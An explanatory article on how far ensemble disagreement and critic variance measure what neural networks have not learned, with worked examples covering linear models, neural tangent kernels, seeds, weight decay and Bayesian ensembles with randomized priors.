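# Ensemble disagreement as a measure of what a neural network has not learned, and how far critic variance can be trusted

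## What ensemble disagreement is and what it is used for

Ensemble disagreement is the spread among the answers that several neural networks, trained for the same task, give for the same input. Engineers use it as a convenient estimate of what the networks have not learned. If ten networks trained on the same data give nearly the same answer, the data was presumably enough to determine it, and if their answers vary widely, it presumably wasn't. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward, this spread helps decide what the program should try next and what it should avoid. Inferring knowledge from agreement is often sound, but it can fail badly because networks can agree on a wrong answer.

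### Networks, ensembles and critics

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes an input, such as a photograph, and computes an output, such as the probability that the photograph shows a dog. The weights start out random, so the first outputs are arbitrary. Training compares the network's outputs on a set of examples with the known answers and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the difference, until the outputs come close to the answers. The support of the training data is the region of inputs from which the examples come. An input unlike any of the examples is called out-of-distribution. Training never corrects the network's output on such an input directly, so that output is a by-product of fitting the examples.

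An ensemble is a set of such models, and each model in it is a member. The members usually share one design and differ only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data. The standard method, deep ensembles, comes from Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell's *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016). They recommended five networks, each trained on the whole dataset with its own random initial weights and shuffled order. They also tried giving each network a different random resample of the data, but the results were worse.

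A critic is a network with a harder job. In reinforcement learning an agent finds itself in a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r and lands in a new state s′. The critic estimates the total reward that will follow from taking a in s:

Q(s, a) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ, the discount, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Nobody can hand the critic the right answer, since most of that total lies in the future. Training therefore uses a stand-in, the target:

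target = r + γ Q(s′, a′)

where a′ is the action the agent would take next. With a reward of 2, a discount of 0.8 and an estimate of 10 for the next state, the target is 2 + 0.8 × 10 = 10. Only the 2 is an observation. The rest is another estimate, usually from a slightly older copy of the critic.

Ensembles of critics also date from 2016, when Osband, Blundell and colleagues, in *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*, trained ten critics with shared lower layers to play Atari games. Their design allowed each critic to learn from its own random portion of the experience, but performance hardly depended on how much experience the critics shared, so in the Atari runs all ten learned from all of it. Each critic had an independent target, meaning one built from its own next-state estimate. With shared targets, all critics learn from one combined estimate. For instance, Clements, Robaglia and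 colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, averaged the estimates of two networks and trained both towards the result.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Ensemble disagreement is supposed to measure epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, and not aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the outcome itself. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with two examples. Uncertainty about a fair coin toss is aleatoric, because heads and tails are equally likely and no amount of study will improve the forecast. Someone who speaks no Swahili may also give even odds on whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but this uncertainty is epistemic, because the word has a definite meaning that they can look up.

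A single forecast can involve both kinds of uncertainty. A meteorologist may be quite sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or may estimate it at 20% but have little confidence in that figure because there is too little data.

The line between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty depends on how the problem is described. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes that overlap when only one feature is measured, so that some cases look random, but separate cleanly when a second feature is added. Many authors define epistemic uncertainty as whatever uncertainty more data would remove. Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that this definition conflicts with the field's standard measure when the extra data comes from the wrong place. It is safer to define epistemic uncertainty as the uncertainty that comes from not knowing the true relation between input and output.

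### Two measures of disagreement

For outputs that are numbers, the measure is the variance of the members' means. Let M members predict μ₁, …, μ_M for some input, with average μ̄. Their disagreement is

(1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ̄)²

and its square root, the standard deviation, is in the same units as the prediction. Some networks also output an estimate σₘ² of the noise in the outcome. The total variance then splits exactly in two, as Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, set out: the average of the σₘ² stands for aleatoric uncertainty and the variance of the μₘ for epistemic. Suppose two members forecast tomorrow's temperature as 18 and 22 degrees, each with a noise variance of 9. The total is 9 + 4 = 13, and only the 4 is disagreement. For critics, the same formula applied to their estimates for one state and action gives the critic variance.

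For outputs that are class probabilities, the usual measure is mutual information. It rests on entropy, H(p) = −Σ p log₂ p, which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome. The disagreement is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the members:

H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ H(pₘ)

If both members of a two-member ensemble output 50/50 over two classes, the averaged prediction and each member's prediction all have an entropy of 1 bit, so the disagreement is 0. If one member is certain of the first class and the other is certain of the second, the averaged prediction is still 50/50, but each member has zero entropy, so the disagreement is 1 bit. One cannot distinguish these cases from the average alone. The name comes from the information one would gain about the answer by learning which member's weights are right.

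Both measures can understate disagreement. Variance compares only the members' mean predictions, so it is zero when one member predicts 0 or 10 with equal probability and another always predicts 5. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) recommends mutual information for such cases because it depends on the whole predicted distribution. However, mutual information is small when the members' predictions differ but are all uncertain. For example, if two members give two classes probabilities of 60/40 and 40/60, they favour opposite classes, but the mutual information is only about 0.03 bits.

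### Five critics

Suppose five untrained critics estimate the value of one action in one state as −3, 1, 4, 0 and 8. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 3.7. After training on the same experience, their estimates are 9.8, 10.1, 10.0, 9.9 and 10.2. The mean is now 10 and the standard deviation is 0.14. The usual interpretation is that the large initial spread shows the critics had not yet learned the action's value, and the small final spread shows they have learned that it is about 10.

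If the true value is 6, however, the mean is wrong by 4, which is about 28 standard deviations. Before training, the mean was also wrong by 4, in the other direction, but that was only about one standard deviation. Training left the error the same size and removed nearly all of the disagreement that would have signaled it.

For any set of estimates, the members' average squared error equals the squared error of their mean plus their variance. Before training, that is 16 + 14 = 30, and afterwards it is 16 + 0.02 = 16.02. The critics' average squared error fell by almost half, entirely because their variance fell. The remaining 16 comes from shared error, which all members make in the same direction and which can't be detected from their disagreement. An inaccurate next-state estimate could cause it. The target computed above was 10, from a reward of 2 and a next-state estimate of 10. If the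 next state is really worth 5, the target should have been 2 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.

### What people use it for

The oldest use of ensemble disagreement is choosing which data to label. *Active Learning Strategies for Efficient Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials Across Diverse Material Systems* (2026) credits Seung and colleagues with formalising it as "query-by-committee", which trains several models and obtains the true answer only where they disagree. Chemists rely on it when they train networks to replace computationally demanding quantum-mechanical calculations. Chepkasov, Shapeev and Kvashnin (2026), in *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials*, report typical committees of three to eight networks, and describe one model of water that covered the liquid, several forms of ice and the surface with air after only 814 reference calculations. For the materials dataset *MP-ALOE* (2025), one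 criterion for selecting a structure was that the standard deviation of its predicted energy exceeded 100 millielectronvolts per atom, roughly the error of an existing model on its own test set.

Agents can explore by trying actions on which the critics disagree. Osband and colleagues' agent picks one critic at random before each game and follows it for the whole game, so it tries different actions in different games where the critics disagree. Other methods add a multiple of the standard deviation of the critics' estimates to their mean, so the agent favors actions it knows little about.

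An agent that has to learn from a fixed record, with no chance to try anything out, needs the opposite sign. An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, take the lowest of N critics' estimates, and show that for normally distributed estimates this amounts to subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean. By their formula the multiple is about 0.6 for two critics, 1.6 for ten and 3.0 for 500. (On one of their benchmark datasets, 500 is how many critics the plain method needed to learn stably.)

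Disagreement can also trigger a fallback. In Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg's *Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections* (2020), ten critics rate each manoeuvre available to a simulated driving agent, and the agent rejects any manoeuvre whose ratings have a standard deviation above 20% of their mean. If it rejects every manoeuvre, the car gives way. This rule removed all collisions in situations like those in training and most collisions in unfamiliar ones. Li, Yu and colleagues, in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026), object that such rules are sensitive to a hand-picked threshold, and instead adjust the strictness of the car's safety constraints to the level of uncertainty.

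None of these rules would catch the mistake in the five-critic example. The lowest trained estimate is 9.8, far above 6, and the ratio of standard deviation to mean is 0.014, well under Hoel and colleagues' limit.

### Three tests of reliability

Ensembles are widely used in deep reinforcement learning, but according to *Quantile of Means* (2026), it is still unclear how or why they produce the kind of uncertainty that exploration requires. Part of the difficulty is that calling an uncertainty estimate "reliable" can mean three different things.

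The shrinkage test checks whether disagreement falls as relevant data is added. Young notes that papers on new uncertainty estimators commonly offer this as validation. The test is worth running, but it is easy to pass, because even a formula that divided by the number of examples and used nothing from the networks would succeed. The added data must be relevant because another thousand photographs of dogs, for example, should not reduce disagreement about ships.

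The ranking test measures whether inputs with more disagreement also have larger errors. This is most of what labelling requires, since the aim is to decide which inputs to label first. Whether disagreement is high on unfamiliar inputs is a separate question, because a network can extrapolate correctly to a state absent from its training data or get a familiar one wrong. Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) score the two separately for their critics in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*. On ranking, Chepkasov and colleagues conclude that committee disagreement correlated only weakly and unreliably with true error in several recent comparisons.

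The calibration test checks whether the spread matches the size of the errors. When the standard deviation is 0.14, errors should be roughly 0.14, and 90% intervals should contain the true value about 90% of the time. Any rule that adds the spread to a reward estimate, or subtracts it, depends on this match because the size of the spread directly changes the result.

Passing one test does not guarantee passing another. If the errors on three inputs are 1, 2 and 4, disagreements of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 rank the inputs perfectly but are ten times too small, and multiplying them by ten would fix this. A disagreement of 2.6 on every input is about the right size overall, but it cannot rank the inputs, and rescaling would not help. The five critics pass the shrinkage test, provided that their training data was relevant, but miss on calibration by a factor of 28. Their ranking cannot be tested because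 there is only one input.

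## Why untrained networks disagree and training brings them together

Untrained networks disagree because each starts from its own random weights. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (Jordan, 2023) tested 60,000 untrained networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. On average they did no better than guessing, which gets 10% right, but differences in their random weights spread individual scores from 6% to 14%.

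Training then fits all the networks to the same labels, so they give about the same output on each training example. Since a network's output usually changes smoothly with its input, their outputs on similar inputs also become closer. Far from the training data, where training doesn't correct the outputs, the networks can keep their initial differences. For a linear model, one can calculate exactly how much of the difference remains.

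### The linear case

Take a model with d weights whose output is f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d. It has n training examples, fewer than it has weights, with the inputs as the rows of a matrix X and the labels in a list y. Each member draws its starting weights w₀ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation α, the initialisation scale. Gradient descent reduces the squared error ½‖Xw − y‖² by taking many small steps in the direction

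−Xᵀ(Xw − y)

This direction is always a weighted sum of the training inputs. The labels affect the size and sign of each contribution, but no step can move the weights in a direction that the inputs don't span. Whatever part of w₀ lies at right angles to all the training inputs therefore stays exactly where it started. If no training input is a combination of the others, the weights end at

w = P w₀ + Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y

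where P removes from a vector everything that lies in the span of the training inputs. The second term is the same for every member. At a query x the members can differ only by x · Pw₀, which equals (Px) · w₀. This is a sum of independent normal variables, each with variance α² times a squared coefficient, so

variance at x = α² ‖Px‖²

The disagreement is the square of the initialisation scale times the squared length of the part of x that lies outside the data's span.

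A linear model with two weights shows this. Suppose the only training input is (1, 0), with label 3. The model's output there is w₁, so training sets w₁ to 3 in every member. The second weight, w₂, is multiplied by zero, so it has no effect on the error and keeps its random starting value, which has variance α². At the query (0.6, 0.8), the output is 1.8 + 0.8w₂, with variance 0.64α². At (0, 1), the output is w₂, so training has not reduced the variance from α².

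| Query | Untrained, α = 1 | Trained, α = 1 | Trained, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 0.64 | 0.0064 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

For linear models, a query is "near the data" if it points in a direction the training data covers, however large it is. The query (10, 0) is ten times as large as anything in the training set, but its variance is 0 because the models all extrapolate identically along that direction.

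Young states the variance formula as a theorem and tested it numerically on a problem with 60 weights and 20 training points. Young used gradient descent to train 256 ensemble members at each of 11 initialisation scales, from about 0.03 to 10, and ran the experiment ten times, for a total of 2,560 members per scale. The measured variance differed from the formula by a median of 1.9%. Estimating a variance from 2,560 random draws would leave an error of about that size even if the formula were exact. The test therefore confirms the algebra, but it can't show that real networks behave like linear models.

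The formula contains no labels, so changing the label in the example from 3 to 300 leaves every entry in the table the same. The five critics that agreed on 10 when the true value was 6 fit this pattern, because in a linear model correct targets would have left exactly the same spread. The variance reflects where the training inputs lie, which is useful for judging how well the data cover a region, but the labels in a well-covered region can still be wrong.

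The engineer also sets the scale of the variance by choosing α. Lowering α from 1 to 0.1 makes every variance a hundred times smaller, even with the same data. The queries stay in the same order, so an ensemble could still pass a ranking test, but its calibration depends on a number that people usually choose to keep training stable. Young shows that the variance equals the Bayesian answer only if α matches the assumed spread of the true weights.

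*Variational Deep Learning via Implicit Regularization* (2025) gives another description of the same result, in which the trained members of such a linear ensemble follow the distribution of weights that fits the data while staying as close as possible to the starting distribution. Gradient descent removes only the disagreement that the data rules out.

### Early stopping, weight decay and resampled data

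Few people train networks exactly this way. They stop training early, penalise large weights, or give each ensemble member different data, and each of these changes the variance, even in the two-weight example.

If training stops early, the first weight doesn't reach 3. Its distance from 3 shrinks as e⁻ᵗ, where t is the training time (the number of steps multiplied by their size), so the variance at (1, 0) is α²e⁻²ᵗ. For α = 1 this is 0.14 at t = 1 and 0.02 at t = 2. With a training input of (0.1, 0), the same reduction would take a hundred times as long, because the rate is proportional to the square of the input. Disagreement therefore lasts longest in directions where the training inputs have only small components. *Early Stopping is Nonparametric Variational Inference* (2015) treats runs from different random starts, stopped early, as samples from a distribution that training gradually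 reshapes. Disagreement in such an ensemble comes partly from missing data and partly from unfinished training, and the variance alone doesn't separate the two.

Weight decay is a penalty that pulls every weight a little towards zero at each step, including the second weight, about which the data contains no information. If the penalty has strength λ and the steps have sizes η₁, η₂, and so on, the second weight is multiplied by about e^(−λΣη). Once λΣη reaches 1, the variance at (0, 1) has fallen from 1 to 0.14, and at 3 it is 0.0025. The members' outputs at (0, 1) are now all close to zero. This is a case of collapse, because the penalty has removed the disagreement without reducing the uncertainty.

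Resampling the training data, by contrast, adds disagreement. Suppose the input (1, 0) appears twice in the data, labelled once as 2 and once as 4. Members trained on both examples all learn to predict 3, so their variance is zero. If each member instead trains on two examples drawn at random from these two, with repeats allowed, a quarter of the members will learn 2, half will learn 3 and a quarter will learn 4, which gives a variance of 0.5. With labels of 1 and 5, the variance would be 2. Unlike the spread from random starting weights, this spread depends on the labels and is larger when they conflict.

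In *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, Jain and Bates (2025) trained ensembles on many randomly reweighted versions of four datasets and split the mutual information into a part from the seed and a part from the data. The data part, which indicates how much resampling would add in practice, was smaller every time. It averaged 0.21 times the seed part for CIFAR-10, 0.42 for news articles, 0.50 for the large photograph collection ImageNet and 0.55 for a set of 900 skin-lesion images. Jain and Bates reweighted the examples because a plain resample omits about 37% of a large dataset, and they suspected this would make networks learn the data less well. The missing data may also be why resampled ensembles have often done worse than ordinary ones.

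Jain and Bates conclude that ordinary ensembles succeed because they capture the larger part of the uncertainty. The measurements show that this part, which comes from the seed, is larger, but not that it is the right size. In the linear model, an engineer can make it as large as they like by raising α. The proof that Jain and Bates's combined estimate is correct applies to large samples and requires identifiable weights, an assumption they call tenuous for deep networks.

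### Very wide networks

The linear calculation also applies approximately to wide neural networks. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) showed that as a network's layers get wider, its outputs change during gradient descent more like those of a linear model. A wide network has so many weights that each needs to change only slightly to fit the data, and over such small changes the output is nearly linear in the weights.

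In this limit a single function, the neural tangent kernel Θ(x, x′), governs training. It is the dot product of two gradients of the output with respect to all the weights, one taken at x and the other at x′. It measures how much a training step on x′ moves the output at x. In an infinitely wide network, the kernel is the same for every seed and doesn't change during training.

He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, write the fully trained network as a sum of two parts:

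shared part = Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ y

leftover part = f₀(x) − Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ f₀(X)

Here f₀ is the random function that the network computed before training. The shared part contains the labels and is identical in all members, so all of the disagreement comes from the leftover part, which contains no labels. The leftover part is the member's initial output at x, minus the best reconstruction of that output from its initial outputs at the training inputs. At a training input, the reconstruction is perfect and the leftover part is zero. At an input that the kernel connects to no training example, there is no reconstruction, and the members disagree as much as they did before training.

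The two-weight model fits this description. Its kernel is the ordinary dot product, so the leftover at (0.6, 0.8) is f₀(0.6, 0.8) − 0.6 f₀(1, 0). That is 0.6w₁ + 0.8w₂ − 0.6w₁, or 0.8w₂, and the variance is again 0.64α². A wide network has many more directions, and nearly every new input lies at least partly outside the span of the data, so the disagreement rises gradually as inputs become less like the training examples. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) derives a similar formula for critics, in which the spread term doesn't depend on the rewards, just as the variance here doesn't depend on the labels.

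Real networks have finite width, so their kernel also varies from seed to seed. *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald, 2022) separates the variance this causes from the variance due to the initial function. The random kernel makes ensemble members generalise differently from the same labels. Its contribution to the variance depends on the labels (doubling them all quadruples its main term) and shrinks in proportion to 1/width. The result that the variance doesn't depend on the labels is therefore exact only at infinite width.

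Kobayashi and colleagues also built ensembles that contained only one of the sources. They isolated the kernel noise by subtracting each network's initial output from its later output, so that every member started as the zero function. They isolated the initial-function noise by starting all members from the same weights and adding a different fixed random network to each. They then used the variance to tell unfamiliar images from familiar ones, with a score of 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation. For networks trained on handwritten digits and tested with pictures of clothing as the unfamiliar images, ordinary ensembles scored 0.974, those with only initial-function noise 0.988 and those with only kernel noise 0.924. But on a much larger network trained on CIFAR-10, the ensembles with only kernel noise tended to do best.

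Those ensembles all had the same data and fitted it almost perfectly. They differed in the kind of randomness the researchers introduced at the start, and neither kind was consistently better. *A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization* (2025) deliberately reduces the effect of the random start with a special initialisation, because its aim is a single dependable network and variation between seeds is a nuisance.

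### Networks that change their features

With a fixed kernel, the network's internal features, such as detectors for edges or textures, never change during training, but much of the success of real networks comes from changes in these features. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2023), in *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations*, study a way of scaling wide networks that preserves this feature learning. They divide the network's output, which is a sum over N units, by N instead of the √N used in neural tangent theory.

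A sum of N random terms of size 1 typically has a size of about √N, so dividing it by √N leaves initial outputs with a variance of about 1 at any width. Dividing by N instead leaves a variance of about 1/N, which is 0.01 for 100 units and 0.0001 for 10,000. Very wide networks scaled this way therefore hardly disagree, even before they have seen any data.

These networks also hardly disagree after training. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, trained them on a stream of fresh examples and compared their outputs on individual test inputs. On an easy image task, networks with as few as 128 channels per layer already behaved much like the widest ones, while a language task required widths of around 4,000. The remaining variance between seeds fell in proportion to 1/width. Networks with the neural tangent scaling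 didn't show this consistency. The choice of scaling factor could therefore determine whether very wide ensembles trained on the same data end up with plenty of disagreement or almost none.

In these experiments, wider networks agreed more with each other and were also more accurate. But variance across seeds measures only part of the error that comes from limited width. Vyas and colleagues found that the average of many narrow networks still did worse than one wide network, so the narrow networks had a shared error in addition to their individual ones. They also found that when training reused the same examples many times, the networks' outputs on those examples no longer converged as width grew.

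Feature learning also changes the variance during training. Bordelon and Pehlevan show that it can reduce the final disagreement in two-layer networks. In deeper networks, variation in the kernel can build up from one layer to the next. As they predicted, their image networks had lower output variance when the networks were wider or feature learning was stronger. However, their theory uses small corrections to the infinite-width limit and becomes less accurate for large training sets and realistic tasks.

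More data also reduces some of the variation between seeds. Elsharkawy, Hooberman and Kahn (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification From Scaling Laws in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much the test loss, a network's average error on new data, varied between seeds in three tasks. Once the training set was large enough, adding more examples reduced the standard deviation of the loss in proportion to its mean. But because the loss is an average, networks with nearly the same loss can still disagree about particular inputs.

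### Different seeds, different solutions

In the linear model, the order of the training examples does not affect where training ends, because every step stays within the span of the data. But the error surface of an ordinary deep network has many separate low regions, and small differences early in training can determine which one the network reaches.

In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) made this the leading explanation of why ensembles work. They trained image networks from different random starts and compared them with snapshots taken along a single run. The snapshots gave similar predictions, while networks from different starts had nearly perpendicular weight vectors and predictions that differed much more. Making variants of one trained network, such as by randomly switching off some of its units, also produced less varied predictions at the same accuracy than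 training from different starts.

The perpendicular weights are weaker evidence than the different predictions. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with all their connections, changes the weight vector but not the function the network computes. Rügamer (2026), in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, analyses further redundancy of this kind in networks with more units than they need. Data can determine the outputs completely and still leave the weights undetermined, so disagreement has to be measured on outputs.

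Very small changes can send two training runs to different solutions. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, made extremely small changes to otherwise identical runs. Changes made early in training reliably caused the runs to diverge, but this sensitivity faded quickly as training went on. This may explain why studies disagree about how much of the variation between runs comes from the initial weights and how much from the data order. Jordan's review cites one study in which fixing the data order made no difference and another in which data order mattered more than the initial weights. A third found that altering a single bit of the starting weights produced the full amount of variation. Jordan reproduced this result, but found that it depended on the length of training.

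Results from language models fit the same explanation. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports on sets of five models with 300 million weights each. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0082 when both the initial weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the weights varied and 0.0072 when only the order did. If the variances from the two sources added, varying both would have given about 0.0105. The figures are rough, with only five models per set, but either source alone seems enough to trigger most of the variation. Varying either one alone also gave most of the benefit of ensembling.

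*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports that neither initial weights nor data order affected accuracy on inputs like those in training, but both affected accuracy on out-of-distribution inputs by similar amounts. As the linear model would suggest, the data fixes the outputs inside its support, and the seed has more influence outside it.

Training can make networks almost equally accurate without making them agree on every familiar-looking input. After 64 passes through the training data, the accuracy of Jordan's networks on CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation of only 0.15 percentage points, down from 1.87 before training. Yet the 60,000 networks still disagreed about one ordinary test photograph, which 36% of them classified correctly.

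### How much of the initial scale survives

In the linear formula, the initialisation scale multiplies everything. Whether it still matters in a real network depends on how that network is trained. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained nine-layer image networks on CIFAR-10 with starting weights multiplied by factors from 0.1 to 2.5. They used plain gradient descent on small batches, with a low learning rate (step size). The networks fitted more than 99.5% of the training labels at every scale, but test accuracy ranged from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest.

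Fitting the labels had not removed the influence of the starting weights. Extending the training from 300 passes through the data to 5,000 left the gap essentially unchanged at about 26 points. Training with Adam, a popular algorithm that adjusts the step size for each weight separately, reduced the gap to 4.3 points. A standard well-tuned recipe, with a high learning rate, weight decay and randomly altered copies of the images, reduced it to zero and reached 94.2% accuracy.

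Das and colleagues explain this with sums that measure how far each process has run. For weight decay the sum is λΣη, where η is the learning rate. This is the same exponent that shrank the second weight in the linear example. For the random noise of small-batch training the sum is Ση²/b, where b is the number of examples in a batch. Because the learning rate is squared, going from 300 passes to 5,000 multiplies this second sum by only about 17, while raising the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.1 multiplies it by 10,000. In the experiments, that increase in learning rate cut the gap from 26.5 points to 8.1 without any weight decay.

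These gaps are differences in average accuracy between scales, and they don't measure disagreement between members that share one scale. A training recipe can remove the effect of the scale and still leave members that disagree. Fort and colleagues trained their smaller networks with Adam, and different seeds still produced clearly different predictions. With a recipe like that, disagreement depends less on what remains of the initial function and more on which solution each run happened to reach. The linear formula no longer gives the size of the disagreement, and changing the learning rate, batch size or weight decay may change it without any new examples.

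## When falling disagreement means falling ignorance

An engineer can shrink disagreement by changing the learning rate or adding weight decay, so a fall in disagreement alone doesn't show that the ensemble has learned. But in an ensemble of linear models trained in a particular way, disagreement exactly equals the remaining uncertainty, whatever the amount of data. Much of the dispute about deep ensembles concerns how far this result carries over to real networks, and what happens when the training data doesn't cover the inputs of interest.

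### Members that sample the posterior

Bayesian statistics uses a probability distribution to describe what someone knows about a weight. The prior is the distribution before any data arrives, and the posterior is the distribution afterwards. Suppose the output is linear in the weights, each weight has an independent normal prior with variance λ, and each label is the true output plus normal noise with variance σ². The posterior is then also normal, with covariance

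(XᵀX/σ² + I/λ)⁻¹

where the rows of X are the training inputs and I is the identity matrix. Each new example adds to XᵀX, which narrows the posterior in the directions that the inputs cover.

Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prove that an ensemble can draw exact samples from this posterior just by fitting models. For each member, the engineer adds fresh random noise with variance σ² to every label, giving ỹ₁, ỹ₂ and so on, and draws a set of weights w̃ from the prior. The member's weights w are those that minimise

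Σ (ỹᵢ − xᵢ·w)² + (σ²/λ) ‖w − w̃‖²

The first term pulls the member towards the noisy labels, and the second pulls it towards its own random draw. The solution is a linear function of normal variables, so it is also normal. The proof consists of checking that its mean and covariance match the posterior's. An equivalent version adds the prior draw to the member's output as a fixed function and trains only the remainder.

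A model with one weight makes the match easy to see. Let every input be 1, and let the prior and the noise both have variance 1. After n observations the posterior variance is 1/(n + 1), which is 0.5 after one observation and 0.01 after 99. Each member's weight is the average of its noisy labels and its prior draw:

w = (ỹ₁ + … + ỹₙ + w̃) / (n + 1)

All members share the original labels, so they differ only through n + 1 independent random numbers, each with variance 1. The average therefore has variance (n + 1)/(n + 1)², or 1/(n + 1), the same as the posterior. Leaving out either kind of randomness breaks the match, as does replacing both with resampling or with different seeds:

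| What differs between members | Variance after 1 observation | Variance after 99 observations |
|---|---|---|
| Prior draws and label noise (exact) | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Prior draws only | 0.25 | 0.0001 |
| Label noise only | 0.25 | 0.0099 |
| Resampled data only | 0 | about 0.01 on average |
| Seed only, trained to convergence | 0 | 0 |

Members that differ only in their seed all minimise the same function, Σ(yᵢ − w)², whose only minimum is the average label, so they all reach it and agree perfectly. They agree even after one observation, when their shared answer still has an expected squared error of 1.

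Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues (2022) prove in *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation* that such an ensemble has no spread in any linear regression whose loss has a single minimum. The linear models in the previous section still disagreed somewhat because they had more weights than examples, so many different sets of weights fitted the data equally well.

Resampling fails with only one observation, because every resample contains the same example, but is about right with 99. This shows why its justification depends on large samples.

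Prior draws alone leave too little variance, and rescaling can't always repair this. Suppose a model has two such weights, with 99 observations of the first and one of the second. The posterior variances are 0.01 and 0.5, but with prior draws alone they are 0.0001 and 0.25. The first needs multiplying by 100 and the second by 2, so no single scale is right for both. Dwaracherla and colleagues turn this into a general lower bound on the mismatch between the ensemble and the posterior, for ensembles whose mean is correct:

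½ Σ ln[(1 + Tγ̄)/(1 + Tγᵢ)]

Here T is the number of examples, γᵢ is the signal-to-noise ratio in direction i, and γ̄ is the average ratio. For 100 examples and two directions with ratios of 1.9 and 0.1, the bound is 0.79 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). If both ratios are 1, the bound is zero.

Like the variance formula for ordinary linear ensembles, the formula for the posterior covariance contains no labels, so independence from the labels is not a defect peculiar to ensembles. If the assumptions about the model and the noise are correct, the inputs alone determine how much remains unknown.

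For neural networks, the method no longer gives exact posterior samples, and Osband and colleagues call the linear result a "sanity check". Some popular methods fail even basic checks like this. Dropout, which switches off random units to produce varied predictions, gives the same spread whether each example appears in the data once or a hundred times. A hundred independent observations with the same value should leave much less uncertainty than one.

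### The large-sample defence of ordinary ensembles

Ordinary deep ensembles have neither prior draws nor label noise, yet they often work well. In October 2025 Jain and Bates offered an explanation. They begin with the uncertainty that a Bayesian would have, measured as the mutual information between the weights and the label at some input. For a large number of examples n, they prove that it is approximately

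(1/2n) Σ σₖ²/pₖ

where pₖ is the true probability of class k and σₖ²/n is the posterior variance of the predicted probability. With two classes this becomes the variance divided by 2p(1 − p). If the predicted probability has a standard deviation of 0.02, the epistemic uncertainty is 0.0008 nats when p is 0.5 and 0.0042 when p is 0.95. The same spread counts about five times as much when the outcome is nearly certain, because there is more to gain from pinning it down. Doubling the data halves both figures.

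The second step replaces the Bayesian calculation with the bootstrap, which refits a model to many randomly reweighted copies of the data. The disagreement among these refitted models has the same leading term as the Bayesian quantity, so the ratio of the two approaches 1 as n grows. In a simulation with a two-weight classifier, 100 refitted models closely resembled 100 samples from the posterior.

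A refitted neural network depends on both its reweighted dataset and its seed. Jain and Bates split the disagreement accordingly. Let p be one network's prediction, p̄_D the average over seeds for reweighted dataset D, and p̄ the average over everything. Then

data part = H(p̄) − average of H(p̄_D)

seed part = average of H(p̄_D) − average of H(p)

The two parts add up to the total disagreement. An ordinary ensemble measures something very close to the seed part, except that all of its members train on the original dataset.

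To compare the quantities on CIFAR-10, they trained 110 networks: ten on the original data and ten on each of ten reweighted versions. Training on ImageNet takes more compute, so they used groups of four there, for a total of 20. The seed part was the larger one on all four of their datasets, and the ordinary ensembles' disagreement was 0.83 to 0.94 times its size. The two also ranked test inputs similarly, with rank correlations from 0.87 to 0.96. They conclude from this that ordinary ensembles capture most of an estimate that is correct for large samples.

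The theorem is only weakly connected to the experiments. It requires that the model class contains the truth, that only one set of weights is best, and that training finds those weights almost exactly. Under these conditions two seeds would reach nearly the same weights, and the seed part would be negligible, as in the one-weight example. In the experiments the seed part was larger than the data part, so the networks cannot have been close to meeting these conditions. The theorem supports an estimate that consists almost entirely of the data part, so it gives no reason to think that an estimate dominated by the seed part has the right size.

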